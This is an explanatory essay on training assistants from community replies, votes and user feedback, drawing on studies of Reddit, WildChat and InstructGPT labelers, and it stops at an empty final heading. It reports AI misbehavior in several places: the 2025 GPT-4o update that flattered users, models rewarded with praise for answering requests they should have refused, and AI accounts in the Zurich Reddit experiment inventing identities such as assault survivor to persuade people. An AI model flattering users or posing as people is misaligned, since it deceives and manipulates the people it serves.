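Askell and colleagues don't claim to list the correct values in the constitution, which is part of the reply. They use "good values" to mean genuine care for others and the practical wisdom to act on it. That is easier to accept than a list of political positions, but somebody still has to decide which replies show care. Askell told Valentine that models should learn to be good "in the same way we teach people to be good". The comparison is limited, because a child learns from many people and grows up to be one person among many, whereas a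 popular assistant talks to millions.

Anthropic also asked outside experts for feedback and expects to consult more, including specialists in law, theology and psychology. But the company picks the experts and decides what to do with their advice. *Open problems with Claude’s constitution*, an otherwise friendly critique, asks Anthropic to promise at least to consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model before any change, and to say publicly if it overrules either. The essay adds that silent changes would be difficult because so much discussion of the constitution will end up in future training data.

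Involving more people doesn't necessarily make the ideal more representative. In a survey of OpenAssistant's contributors, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Only 270 people answered, about 2% of the volunteers, and they were recruited through the project's Discord server, where the most active members were more likely to see the survey. The figures for all contributors could therefore be different, but a small number of people contributed a large share of the data, much as on Naver News and Reddit. Thousands of volunteers may have represented the public less well than a carefully chosen panel of a few hundred would.

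InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Any two of them agreed on about 73% of comparisons. To see what this means, suppose every comparison divided the contractors in the same way, with a share p on the larger side. Two random contractors then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²,

which equals 0.73 when p is about 0.84. So roughly one contractor in six would disagree with the majority on a typical comparison. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so many records may reflect a minority view with nothing to mark them as such.

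A second group of contractors, hired through the same companies without any screening, agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more often than the screened contractors. This suggests that the screening, which could have favored people who thought like the researchers, didn't create an unusually like-minded team. The comparison doesn't show what people outside those companies would have chosen.

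Ouyang and colleagues did not claim to have found the right people to define an ideal assistant. They write that no single model can satisfy everyone's preferences, and suggest building models that adapt to different groups. For text that mainly affects a minority, they think it might make sense to give that group's labelers more weight. Both approaches would still require someone to decide which groups to consider.

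Language and money also affect whose ideal a model learns. More than 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English. Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset*, trained a model on equal amounts of French and English because they worried that a mostly English model gives answers suited to English speakers, even about cooking. They released two instruction-tuned versions as demonstrations but couldn't afford to collect the feedback needed for a full assistant. Groups that can't afford to collect feedback often have to use an ideal that someone else has paid for.

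Still, this objection is a weak argument for the community target. A few heavy posters set much of a forum's tone too, and nobody chose them for their judgment. A written ideal is at least easier for critics to dispute than the habits of a thousand anonymous posters. The objection has more force against a company that publishes its ideal but lets nobody outside change it. OpenAssistant was more open, since anyone could propose changes to its guidelines on GitHub.

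### The objection that assistants all sound the same

Zhou and colleagues deliberately made LIMA's replies uniform. In the replies they wrote themselves, they often acknowledged the question before answering it, and early tests suggested that this consistent format improved the model. For example, LIMA begins its advice to a parent whose six-year-old finds other children boring with "That's great that your daughter is so smart!"

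Preference training can make replies uniform even when nobody intends it and the judges disagree. Leaving out a term that preserves general language skills, Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT to maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

Here r is the reward model's score, π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. At the maximum, this expression has to have the same value for every reply. Otherwise, moving some probability to a reply with a higher value would raise the average. It follows that

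π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose 60% of labelers prefer a warm reply to the tenant, 40% prefer a blunt one, and the model initially gives each half the time. A reward model that fits these judgments scores the warm reply higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

| β | Warm replies | Blunt replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

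In this example, β affects the labelers' preferences the way temperature affects a forum's replies. At β = 1, the model reproduces the labelers' disagreement. At β = 0.1, it almost never uses the tone that a large minority prefers. Real training doesn't reach the exact maximum. A model can also learn from context which users want a blunt answer, but without such clues, a slight majority can decide the tone for everyone.

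How much this matters depends on what becomes uniform. Two tenants in the same state should get the same answer about a legal deadline, and if 40% of a forum's members know the deadline, the variety in the forum's answers doesn't make it better. Uniformity matters more for humor, bluntness or advice on whether a deposit is worth a fight, because people reasonably want different things.

Community replies don't reliably solve this problem either. The model that Ghaffari and colleagues tuned on Reddit comments became more repetitive. But their adapters differed in tone, so a developer who trained many could still offer more choice than a single assistant does. Having many writers may also help. According to Kilcher and colleagues, some users found OpenAssistant's models "less robotic" than commercial ones, but those reports are anecdotal, and the models differed in many other ways.

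It is probably a bigger concern if models all make the same mistakes than if they all have the same manners. Models already tend to share wrong answers, as the test on Colombian law showed. It isn't clear how much of this comes from assistant training, but developers who train on one another's synthetic replies can only add to it. On a forum, another member may point out that the 60-day deadline is out of date. LIMA's filters removed answers that referred to other answers, which also removed many of the examples of people correcting each other.

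## What changes when the community judges replies instead of writing them?

Community members also judge one another's replies, most often by voting. Training on those votes gives a model that writes what members like, which can differ a lot from what they usually write. Votes also depend on a reply's timing, its wit and whether readers agree with it. An assistant's users judge its replies too, by clicking a thumbs-up or complaining, and training on their feedback can make a model more useful or more flattering.

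### From votes to training pairs

Raw vote counts are unfair to late replies, because early ones have more time to collect votes. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, therefore counted one Reddit comment as better than another only if it appeared later and still got more votes. Suppose the tenant's question about the missing deposit gets three comments:

| Time | Comment | Votes |
|---|---|---|
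| 9:00 | "Ha, good luck." | 12 |
| 11:00 | "File in small claims, they always fold." | 30 |
| 15:00 | "The deadline depends on your state. Which one are you in?" | 10 |

The small-claims comment is preferred to the joke. The third comment has the fewest votes, but it is left out of every pair because most readers may have left before it was posted. The rule is cautious, but it is biased against the first comment in a thread, which can appear in a pair only as the less preferred reply.

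Kumar and colleagues also required the winner to have at least twice as many votes as the loser and kept at most five pairs per thread. To limit the influence of length, they dropped pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other. They still collected over a million pairs from 187 subreddits about science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality.

A reward model then learns to score each winner above the loser. For a question x on forum r, with winner y⁺ and loser y⁻, the loss is

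−log σ(f(r, x, y⁺) − f(r, x, y⁻)),

where f is the model's score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), the usual formula for the predicted chance that y⁺ wins. Say the model starts by giving the small-claims comment 0.7 and the joke 1.2. It then gives the actual winner a 38% chance, and the loss is 0.97. Training raises the first score and lowers the second. Once the small-claims comment leads by two points, the loss is 0.13, so there is little left to correct.

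This loss treats a narrow win and a landslide alike. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, used a version that depends on the size of the win:

max(0, λ − (f(x, y⁺) − f(x, y⁻))), with λ = log₁₀(votes for y⁺ / votes for y⁻).

The loss reaches zero only when an answer with ten times as many votes as another scores at least one point higher, or 0.3 points higher if it has twice as many votes.

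Neither loss depends on how common a kind of reply is. Suppose 10% of the replies on the renters' forum are jokes, but a joke beats a serious reply in three comparisons out of four. A reward model that fits these votes scores jokes higher by log 3, or about 1.1. A developer then takes a model that imitates the forum perfectly and trains it to maximize this reward, with a penalty β for moving away from the starting point. The share of jokes rises from 10% to 25% at β = 1, to 50% at β = 0.5, and to 96% at β = 0.2. The model no longer meets the community target, because members vote for jokes but write them only 10% of the time.

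One advantage of votes over replies is that vote totals probably include many people who read a forum but never post, since voting takes less effort than writing. However, because Reddit doesn't release individual votes, a developer can't limit the influence of someone who votes all day the way they can cap the number of training replies from one account.

### Telling the model whose votes they are

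The same comment can do well in r/askliberal and badly in r/Conservative. Kumar and colleagues therefore put the subreddit's name in front of each question and tested whether this helped.

| Topic | Reward accuracy without name | Reward accuracy with name | Wins for tuning with names | Wins for the wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
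| History | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 46.1% |

The first two columns of results show how often a reward model gave the winning comment the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time. Including the community's name raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.2 points, and it generally helped more where communities differ in values than where they differ mainly in subject.

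The gain may be small partly because the question often indicates which community it came from. A question about string theory, for example, probably wasn't posted in a gardening forum. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the subreddit from the question, and found that naming the subreddit helped their tuned model slightly less when the guess was easy.

That model was Llama 2 7B. The researchers first fine-tuned it on winning comments, then used Direct Preference Optimization on the pairs. This method applies the same loss as the reward model, but replaces the score f with

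β log(π(y | r, x) / π₀(y | r, x)),

where π₀ is the model before this step.

GPT-4 then predicted which of two replies would get more upvotes. The fourth column gives the win rate of the model tuned with subreddit names against one tuned on the same pairs without them. For the last column, the researchers gave the first model the name of a random subreddit from the same topic and compared its replies with those it wrote under the right name. The replies written under the wrong name lost in every topic, most clearly in politics. So the model had learned something about particular communities beyond the fact that a name usually comes first.

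Fine-tuning on the winning comments alone taught the model much less. Adding subreddit names at that stage gave win rates of 50% to 52% in four topics and 55% in history. Imitation can capture differences between communities, as the separate models trained on Democrats' and Republicans' tweets showed. But here a single model had to distinguish up to 71 subreddits by name, and it seems to have needed examples of what each one disliked.

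Human annotators preferred the model given subreddit names, but by a smaller margin than GPT-4 did. They compared replies to 239 questions from eight subreddits and chose the model with names 46.5% of the time and the model without them 37.1%, with the rest ties. The gap was widest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. Results were mixed for history, which had the biggest gain in GPT-4's judgments. Most of the annotators were not regular members (only 13% used the subreddit daily), and all of them were guessing what others would upvote.

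### Can a model predict what a community will like?

GPT-4's verdicts are useful only if models can judge a community's taste. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VASTU* on 75,000 Reddit comments from 15 communities. Half scored in the top 5% for their community, and half in the bottom 70%. Leaving out the comments in between makes the task easier.

The main measure was AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen popular comment above a randomly chosen unpopular one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If a model gives two popular comments 0.9 and 0.4, and two unpopular ones 0.6 and 0.2, there are four ways to pair a popular comment with an unpopular one. The model ranks every pair correctly except 0.4 and 0.6, so its AUROC is 0.75.

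| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Choosing the less toxic comment | 0.45 |
| DialogRPT, trained on scores from across Reddit | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with the community's description and the preceding comment | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned and given the same context | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, tuned on all 15 communities together | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT, tuned on each community separately | 0.74 |

GPT-4o scored 0.62, the best result for any prompted model. ModernBERT did better after a little training on the community's votes, even though it is far smaller. It is an encoder, a kind of model that classifies text instead of writing it.

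The table overstates the gap somewhat, because the prompted models only answered yes or no and AUROC rewards finer distinctions. For yes-or-no answers, AUROC is the average of the share of popular comments accepted and the share of unpopular comments rejected. A model that accepts 20% of the popular comments and rejects 96% of the unpopular ones gets only 0.58, regardless of its confidence in each answer. On F1, a measure that balances missed comments against false alarms, GPT-4o reached 0.48 with its best prompt. Tuned Gemma scored only slightly higher, at 0.49, but ModernBERT reached 0.72.

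Training ModernBERT on each community separately added only 0.01. Either the communities largely like the same things, or the pooled model could identify a comment's community from its text.

With plain prompts, the models rejected more than 80% of the popular comments. Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's errors and found that it often rejected short, witty or profane comments as low effort or unprofessional. In gaming communities, it dismissed inside jokes as irrelevant. It also accepted comments in r/AskHistorians that sounded authoritative but were wrong or missed the nuance that experts expect. The model judged forum comments as if they were an assistant's replies. The researchers suspect that safety training caused this, though they didn't test any models without it.

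The comments date from 2016 and 2017, and the prompted models were GPT-4o, its smaller version and GPT-5-mini, so today's best models might do better. More reasoning may not be enough, because GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model, did worst. The results also weaken the case for naming communities, since GPT-4 had to make the same kind of guess in those tests and agreed with the annotators' majority 69.8% of the time.

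*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) found similar limits in a broader test covering 6,919 Reddit communities. It gave 17 models a community's profile, a post and usually about four comments, and asked which comment the community had liked most. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for small communities, which a general assistant is also most likely to serve badly.

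### What a vote measures

Choosing the less toxic comment was slightly worse than guessing at picking the one the community preferred, though it should have been better if people disliked hostile comments. The figure varied by about 0.05 between communities, so toxicity probably made no difference in some of them. The average is probably low partly because toxicity detectors react to swearing, which many communities enjoy.

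In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) studied posts instead of comments. They analyzed 11 million posts from 100 subreddits in 2020, comparing posts by users with similar histories in the same community. A standard rise in toxicity slightly lowered a post's odds of a high score, by about 5%. Clear writing raised the odds by about 40% and a discussion-starting style by about 43%, while posts that consisted mostly of questions had about 30% lower odds. These estimates assume that nothing unmeasured affects both how people write and how well their posts do, which is hard to guarantee.

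Tentative language also lowered a post's chances, whereas InstructGPT's paid labelers seem to have rewarded hedging. Neither preference has much to do with how certain a model should be.

New accounts had about 6% lower odds of a high score than established ones, even after the researchers controlled for the author's record and the text, so a vote can partly reflect who is speaking. Votes also depend on earlier votes, because popular replies become easier to find and so collect more. Requiring the winning reply to be the later one removes the advantage of early comments but not this effect.

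Vote totals also hide disagreement. A score of 5 could mean 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes, or 100 upvotes and 95 downvotes. The first comment is mildly popular, while the second has divided the forum. A reward model given only the score can't distinguish them.

Even a sincere vote for quality can be misleading, because voters see each reply alongside the others in the thread. A joke may be the most welcome comment when other people have already explained the law, but a tenant who asks an assistant gets only one reply and needs it to contain the explanation. LIMA avoided this problem by selecting Reddit replies by hand, but relied on votes for Stack Exchange, where members reward useful answers.

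Even votes from Stack Exchange can produce a poor preference model. Rosset and colleagues trained a small one on votes for the site's answers, then asked people to compare various language models' answers to 500 difficult research questions. The preference model's choices matched the human majority's only 38.3% of the time, which is worse than chance. In one comparison, people preferred GPT-4's answers to ChatGPT's 94% of the time, and the preference model's choices matched theirs in only 28% of cases.

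The preference model had learned only from votes on answers that people wrote for a forum, and it gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people liked. This seems to have happened mainly because the forum voters had never judged that kind of writing. The voters didn't necessarily have bad taste, since people in a direct comparison preferred a ChatGPT answer to the top-voted human one only 57% of the time.

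The voting data also lacks many kinds of bad answers, because people rarely post a reply about gardening under a question about databases. The researchers added such mismatches by pairing questions with answers to related questions. This made the model much better at finding the top-voted answer in a mixed list, raising its score from 31 to 64 on a scale where always ranking that answer first gives 100 and always ranking it second gives 50. But its agreement with people on the research questions fell slightly, to 34.2%.

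Adding pairs of answers written by a language model helped there. Pairs in which the better answer drew on relevant sources and the worse one had none raised agreement to 56.5%. Further pairs, such as true answers against subtly corrupted ones, raised it to 66.8%, slightly above GPT-4's 65.4%. The training data still included the votes, but most of the improvement came from the researchers' own ideas of a good answer.

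### When users reward flattery

An assistant's users judge its replies one at a time, and usually nobody else sees the conversation. This avoids some problems with forum votes, since no reply benefits from being posted early and users don't see how others voted. But the person judging a reply is also the person it is about, so training on these judgments can reward flattery.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version praised users' poor ideas, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. This is the best-known case of *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

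That May, OpenAI wrote that it had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off. But the model did well on the standard tests, users in a trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release.

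Suppose, for example, that the tenant has broken a window and asks whether the landlord must still return the full deposit. The main reward scores an honest "probably not" 0.6 points above a flattering "of course". The thumbs reward scores the flattering reply one point higher. If the developer adds the thumbs reward with a weight of 0.3, the honest reply still leads by 0.3. With a weight of 0.8, the flattering reply leads by 0.2. The thumbs reward may still favor the better reply on most other questions, so average quality could rise while the model becomes less honest on this one.

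An experiment suggests why such clicks favor agreement. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 participants talk to assistants with different opinions and personalities. Participants consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and rated them as more trustworthy, competent and warm. Matching personalities had little or no effect. Users who give a thumbs-up because an answer seems competent may therefore be partly rewarding a shared opinion.

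Forum voters also reward agreement, but with the group's opinion rather than an individual user's. A model trained on one forum's votes would keep giving that forum's opinion, even to a newcomer who disagrees. A model that learns to please individual users can instead agree with a tenant in one conversation and with the tenant's landlord in the next.

Some praise comes from users who want something harmful. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, where many people were testing models. In both datasets, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Some users praised a model for answering a request it should have refused, often to encourage it to go further. Training on such praise would teach the model to answer these requests.

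### Learning from what users write next

Users also rarely praise replies. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify users' messages in WildChat. Only 1.25% expressed satisfaction, but 26.5% asked again with some feedback, such as a request for more detail. Developers can learn more from this feedback than from a click, because it often describes what was wrong.

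Liu and colleagues tested whether this information makes better training data. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write replacements for replies that had drawn complaints. They gave it the complaint for one set of replacements and only the original request for the other. They then fine-tuned two small models on each set, using conversations from each of the two collections.

The complaints helped with short questions in three of four comparisons. On longer and harder requests they hurt in all four, in one case cutting the score from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to guess at unstated preferences, which is harmful when the request is already precise. A user may be right to complain that a pasta recipe isn't vegan, but the next person who asks for pasta may want a recipe with cheese.

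Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is better than such results suggest. They first removed complaints that reflected only one user's taste, which left about 48% of the complaints. Then they had models revise the criticized replies with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53% and 26%.

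The researchers also looked at cases where only the version with feedback fixed the problem. A strong judge model preferred that version 34% of the time when the larger model wrote both, and 54% when the smaller one did. They argue that judges who can't see the problem reward other changes instead. This is a good reason to doubt evaluations that rely on a judge model, including those in the study by Liu and colleagues.

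It doesn't settle the dispute, though, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions and didn't train a model on them. They also used another model to judge whether each problem was fixed, and on the real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with a human check (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement was much better, at 0.81, on answers the researchers had deliberately corrupted. Feedback helped on those answers too, raising the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller one's from 42.7% to 77.9%. So feedback clearly helps a model correct a reply, but these results don't establish whether training on the corrections helps with new requests.

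Jin and colleagues at Meta had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite its replies in response to users' complaints, then trained it to prefer the rewrites to the originals. When a judge model compared Llama's replies to new requests with ChatGPT's original replies, Llama won 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% after. Training on rewrites made without the complaints raised its win rate only to 46.3%. Ten people compared the trained model directly with the original and preferred the trained one 72.6% of the time.

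Most of this gain depended on filtering. The researchers dropped low-quality examples and any rewrite that a separate reward model scored below the original. Performance on requests from real users rose by 23.4 points with the filter and by only 2.5 without it. The training data therefore reflected the reward model's standard as well as the users' complaints.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to use follow-up messages without a reward model or rewritten replies. They show the model the user's next message o and check how this changes the probability of each token yᵢ in the earlier reply y to the conversation x:

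Aᵢ = log(π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)),

where y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the reply before that token. Training makes a token more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model began an e-mail to the landlord with "Hey", which had a probability of 20%, and the user then asked for a formal tone. If "Hey" would have had a probability of only 2% after that message, Aᵢ is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and the model learns to avoid it. If the user had instead asked what 27 times 4 is, the probability would hardly have changed, so the model would have learned almost nothing.

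The researchers trained several models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that others had selected because they contained user feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five of the main tests, mostly by one to three points. Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on a test of general helpfulness but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard math and coding prompts. With randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B gained less and did slightly worse on the hard prompts. Training on unfiltered feedback therefore did little harm in this experiment, but it didn't help much either.

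The benefit came from the users' reactions, not the replies they were reacting to. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on those replies, which came from older OpenAI models, lowered its general helpfulness score from 37.9 to 18.9.

The same method can adapt a model to one person. A judge preferred the adapted model to the original over 85% of the time after only 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual replies. When the user's preferences reversed, the model soon adapted to the new ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could exploit this to steer a model toward unsafe behavior over time, because the method doesn't distinguish harmless preferences from harmful ones.

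People may also upvote replies they wouldn't want from an assistant. Someone can enjoy the joke about the landlord on the renters' forum and still want the assistant to skip it. Jin and colleagues used a model to infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. By its estimate, 84.5% preferred a serious, formal tone, 4.9% preferred a casual, humorous one, and the rest had no clear preference. The true gap may be smaller, because these are only estimates and the users often wanted help with work or writing. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the success of witty, profane comments on Reddit.

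### Asking people who didn't volunteer an opinion

Forum voters and WildChat users choose to take part, so neither group represents the public. Researchers can instead recruit people and record each person's preferences. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released a data set of this kind, PRISM, in 2024. It covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, who rated replies from 21 language models in about 8,000 conversations on topics of their choice. They also answered questions about themselves and what they want from an assistant.

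Community Alignment, which researchers at Meta released in 2025, is larger but covers fewer countries. About 3,000 people in five countries made nearly 200,000 comparisons. The researchers generated candidate replies to reflect different values, because several replies from the same model tend to be too similar to reveal what people disagree about. If every reply to the tenant is polite and cautious, the comparisons won't show that some people would have preferred a blunt one.

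Unlike Reddit's vote totals, both data sets link each judgment to a person, so a developer can see whether a reply with 60% support is mildly popular everywhere or loved in one country and disliked in another. The developer can also give each person equal weight, or train a model that adapts to different groups, much as Kumar and colleagues did with subreddit names. But recruiting people costs far more than downloading votes, and neither project covers nearly as many communities as the thousands in CommunityBench. A small forum's norms are therefore still much easier to learn from its own votes, despite their flaws, than from a survey that may include none of its members.

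## What happened when both approaches were tried on the same task?

Few studies have compared a model tuned on a community's replies with a general assistant on the same task. In the three below, the general assistants did better on most measures, though the conditions also differed in other ways. For personal conflicts, however, a forum's verdicts may be a better guide than the assistants' usual replies.

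### Changing minds on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on the forum and counted the deltas those comments received. The extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* summarizes the results.

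The researchers randomly assigned each new post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, general assistants wrote a reply from the post alone. In the personalized condition, they also received another model's guesses at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's history. In the community-aligned condition, the reply came from a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on earlier comments that had earned deltas.

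| Who wrote the comment | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General assistants | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| General assistants, personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Model tuned on winning comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Forum members | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The tuned model won deltas about three times as often as forum members did, but about half as often as the general assistants. The test favored the community target, because the training data left out the comments that changed nobody's mind. A model that imitated all the forum's comments would presumably have done worse.

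The three AI conditions had only 478 posts in total. Assuming an even split, the generic condition led the tuned model by 7.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 15 points. So the tuned model probably did worse, but the difference could be tiny or very large.

Tuning may not explain the whole difference, either. GPT-4o wrote all the drafts in the community-aligned condition, while a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the others. If Claude argued better than GPT-4o, the mix would have won even if tuning had no effect. The comparison lacks the obvious control, GPT-4o without tuning.

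In every condition, the system generated 16 drafts, and a judge model picked one in a knockout tournament. Selection helps more when the drafts vary more, because the best of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. Three models may well produce more varied drafts than one. The judge may also have picked the wrong drafts from the tuned model, since prompted models are poor at predicting which comments a forum will like.

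The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but dropped more than half because the posts were later deleted. If one kind of reply made people more likely to delete their posts, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. The comparison with the forum's members isn't quite equal either, because each AI comment was picked as the best of 16 drafts and the members' comments weren't. The AI comments also usually went up within minutes, though the researchers report that the results held when they controlled for timing.

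The experiment also measured persuasion rather than quality, since a delta means that a comment changed the poster's mind, whether or not the new opinion is better or the argument was true. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, one account claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault, and another claimed to have been a surrogate mother. Others posed as doctors, lawyers or veterans. By most definitions, a good assistant doesn't invent identities like these. So the experiment compared general assistants with a tuned model as persuaders, and neither was aimed at the ideal-assistant target.

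The forum's users had not consented to the experiment, and its rules banned undisclosed AI accounts. The researchers contacted the moderators only after collecting the data. In their prompt, they falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent. The moderators filed a complaint, and the university's ethics committee formally warned the project's leader, although it considered any harm minor. The researchers then decided not to publish the study, so this account of the results relies on a short abstract.

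### Answering toxic comments

*Counterspeech* means replying to a toxic comment to challenge it or calm things down, instead of deleting it. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, compared many ways of getting a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to do this. They tuned copies on combinations of three data sets:

- 500 curated rebuttals of hate speech
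- 2,974 replies that people had written to intervene in hateful Reddit conversations
- about 7,500 ordinary comments and replies from five political subreddits

For some versions, the prompt also included earlier messages in the thread or the author's past comments. All 36 versions answered the same 128 toxic comments, and about 4,800 crowdworkers rated replies from seven of the versions.

The table shows how often those seven versions failed on automatic measures. A reply counts as toxic if Google's Perspective API, a text-scoring tool, scores it above 0.5. It counts as unmoderating if it contains no sign of an attempt to moderate, such as a request to the author or an appeal to a norm.

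| Tuned on | Added to the prompt | Toxic | Unmoderating | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 56 |
| Nothing | Thread | 0% | 0% | 59 |
| Nothing | Thread, past comments | 0% | 0% | 74 |
| Interventions | Past comments | 5.5% | 35.9% | 12 |
| Rebuttals, interventions | Past comments | 3.1% | 65.6% | 14 |
| Rebuttals, ordinary replies | Nothing | 13.3% | 80.5% | 19 |
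| Rebuttals, ordinary replies | Thread, past comments | 8.6% | 90.6% | 17 |

Raters found the replies of all four tuned versions more human-like than the plain model's, but less relevant, adequate, truthful and persuasive. Adding the thread and past comments to the plain model's prompt, without tuning, improved its replies slightly. When raters saw only the toxic comment and the reply, they judged these replies significantly more adequate and more likely to persuade the comment's author than those written without the added context.

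The toxicity came mainly from the ordinary Reddit replies. A version tuned only on the curated rebuttals was toxic 0.8% of the time, and adding the ordinary replies raised this to 13.3%. By the same threshold, 19.4% of the ordinary comment-reply pairs were toxic.

But the curated rebuttals were the main reason moderation got worse. The version tuned on them alone failed to moderate in 82.8% of its replies. The rebuttals argue against a hateful claim without addressing the person who made it. If someone insults immigrants, a rebuttal might be "Most of them work and pay taxes", while a moderator might write "Please make your point without insulting people". Both replies are reasonable, but the researchers wanted the moderator's. Curated data can therefore teach a model the wrong ideal if the people who wrote it had a different job in mind.

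Cima and colleagues never tuned a version of the model on ordinary Reddit replies alone, so their study doesn't test the community target by itself. The two rated versions trained without ordinary replies also did worse than the untuned model, so the ratings mostly compare tuning with no tuning. The tuned versions also wrote much shorter replies, and raters may have preferred longer ones.

However, the ratings probably understate the harm from tuning. The researchers showed raters only the 20 most typical replies from each version, none of which was toxic. The raters also agreed poorly with one another, and they only guessed whether a reply would persuade someone, which could differ from what people do after reading it. Cima and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI replies adapted to the hateful post increased toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts.

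### Writing political arguments

Churina and Jaidka (2024), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Noisy Data for Political Argument Generation and Post Guidance*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write political comments from lists of keywords. They tuned one version on 8,682 Reddit posts and another on 25,527 posts from Twitter and Reddit. For comparison, they prompted the model with instructions, with or without a few examples. The Perspective API scored all the comments, as well as the real posts. These are the average scores for Reddit:

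| Comments | Respect | Compassion | Curiosity | Affinity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Prompted with examples | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Tuned on Reddit posts | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

The tuned version imitated the community better, since it was closer to the real posts on every measure except respect. But a developer who wants civil comments would choose the prompted version, which had less than a third of the tuned version's toxicity.

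The paper's abstract says that the models tuned on Reddit data had the highest discussion quality, but its results section says that prompting is more likely to produce good arguments. The scores partly support both claims, because the tuned version showed more compassion and affinity, while the prompted version showed more respect and curiosity. However, the high curiosity score may only show that the model followed instructions, since one of the two prompt styles told it to ask questions.

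Churina and Jaidka describe the comments generated with the polite prompt as overly formal and robotic. The tone was not always polite. One comment invited readers to work together toward accountable government, then added the hashtag "#sheisacrook".

Removing uncivil posts from the data also brought little improvement. But scores for the cleaned data were reported only with prompting, not with tuning, so this doesn't settle whether cleaner data would produce a better tuned model. In the LIMA experiments, tuning on filtered Stack Exchange answers worked better than tuning on unfiltered ones.

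Nobody asked readers whether these arguments convinced them. The closest thing to a test of substance is a small count of argumentative moves in comments based on Twitter data. The human arguments contained ten claims that appealed to outside sources, compared with four from the tuned model, two from the model prompted with examples and none from the model given only instructions. These counts are too small to be strong evidence, but they suggest tuning may teach some habits of argument that a civility score doesn't measure.

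### When a forum's verdict may be the better guide

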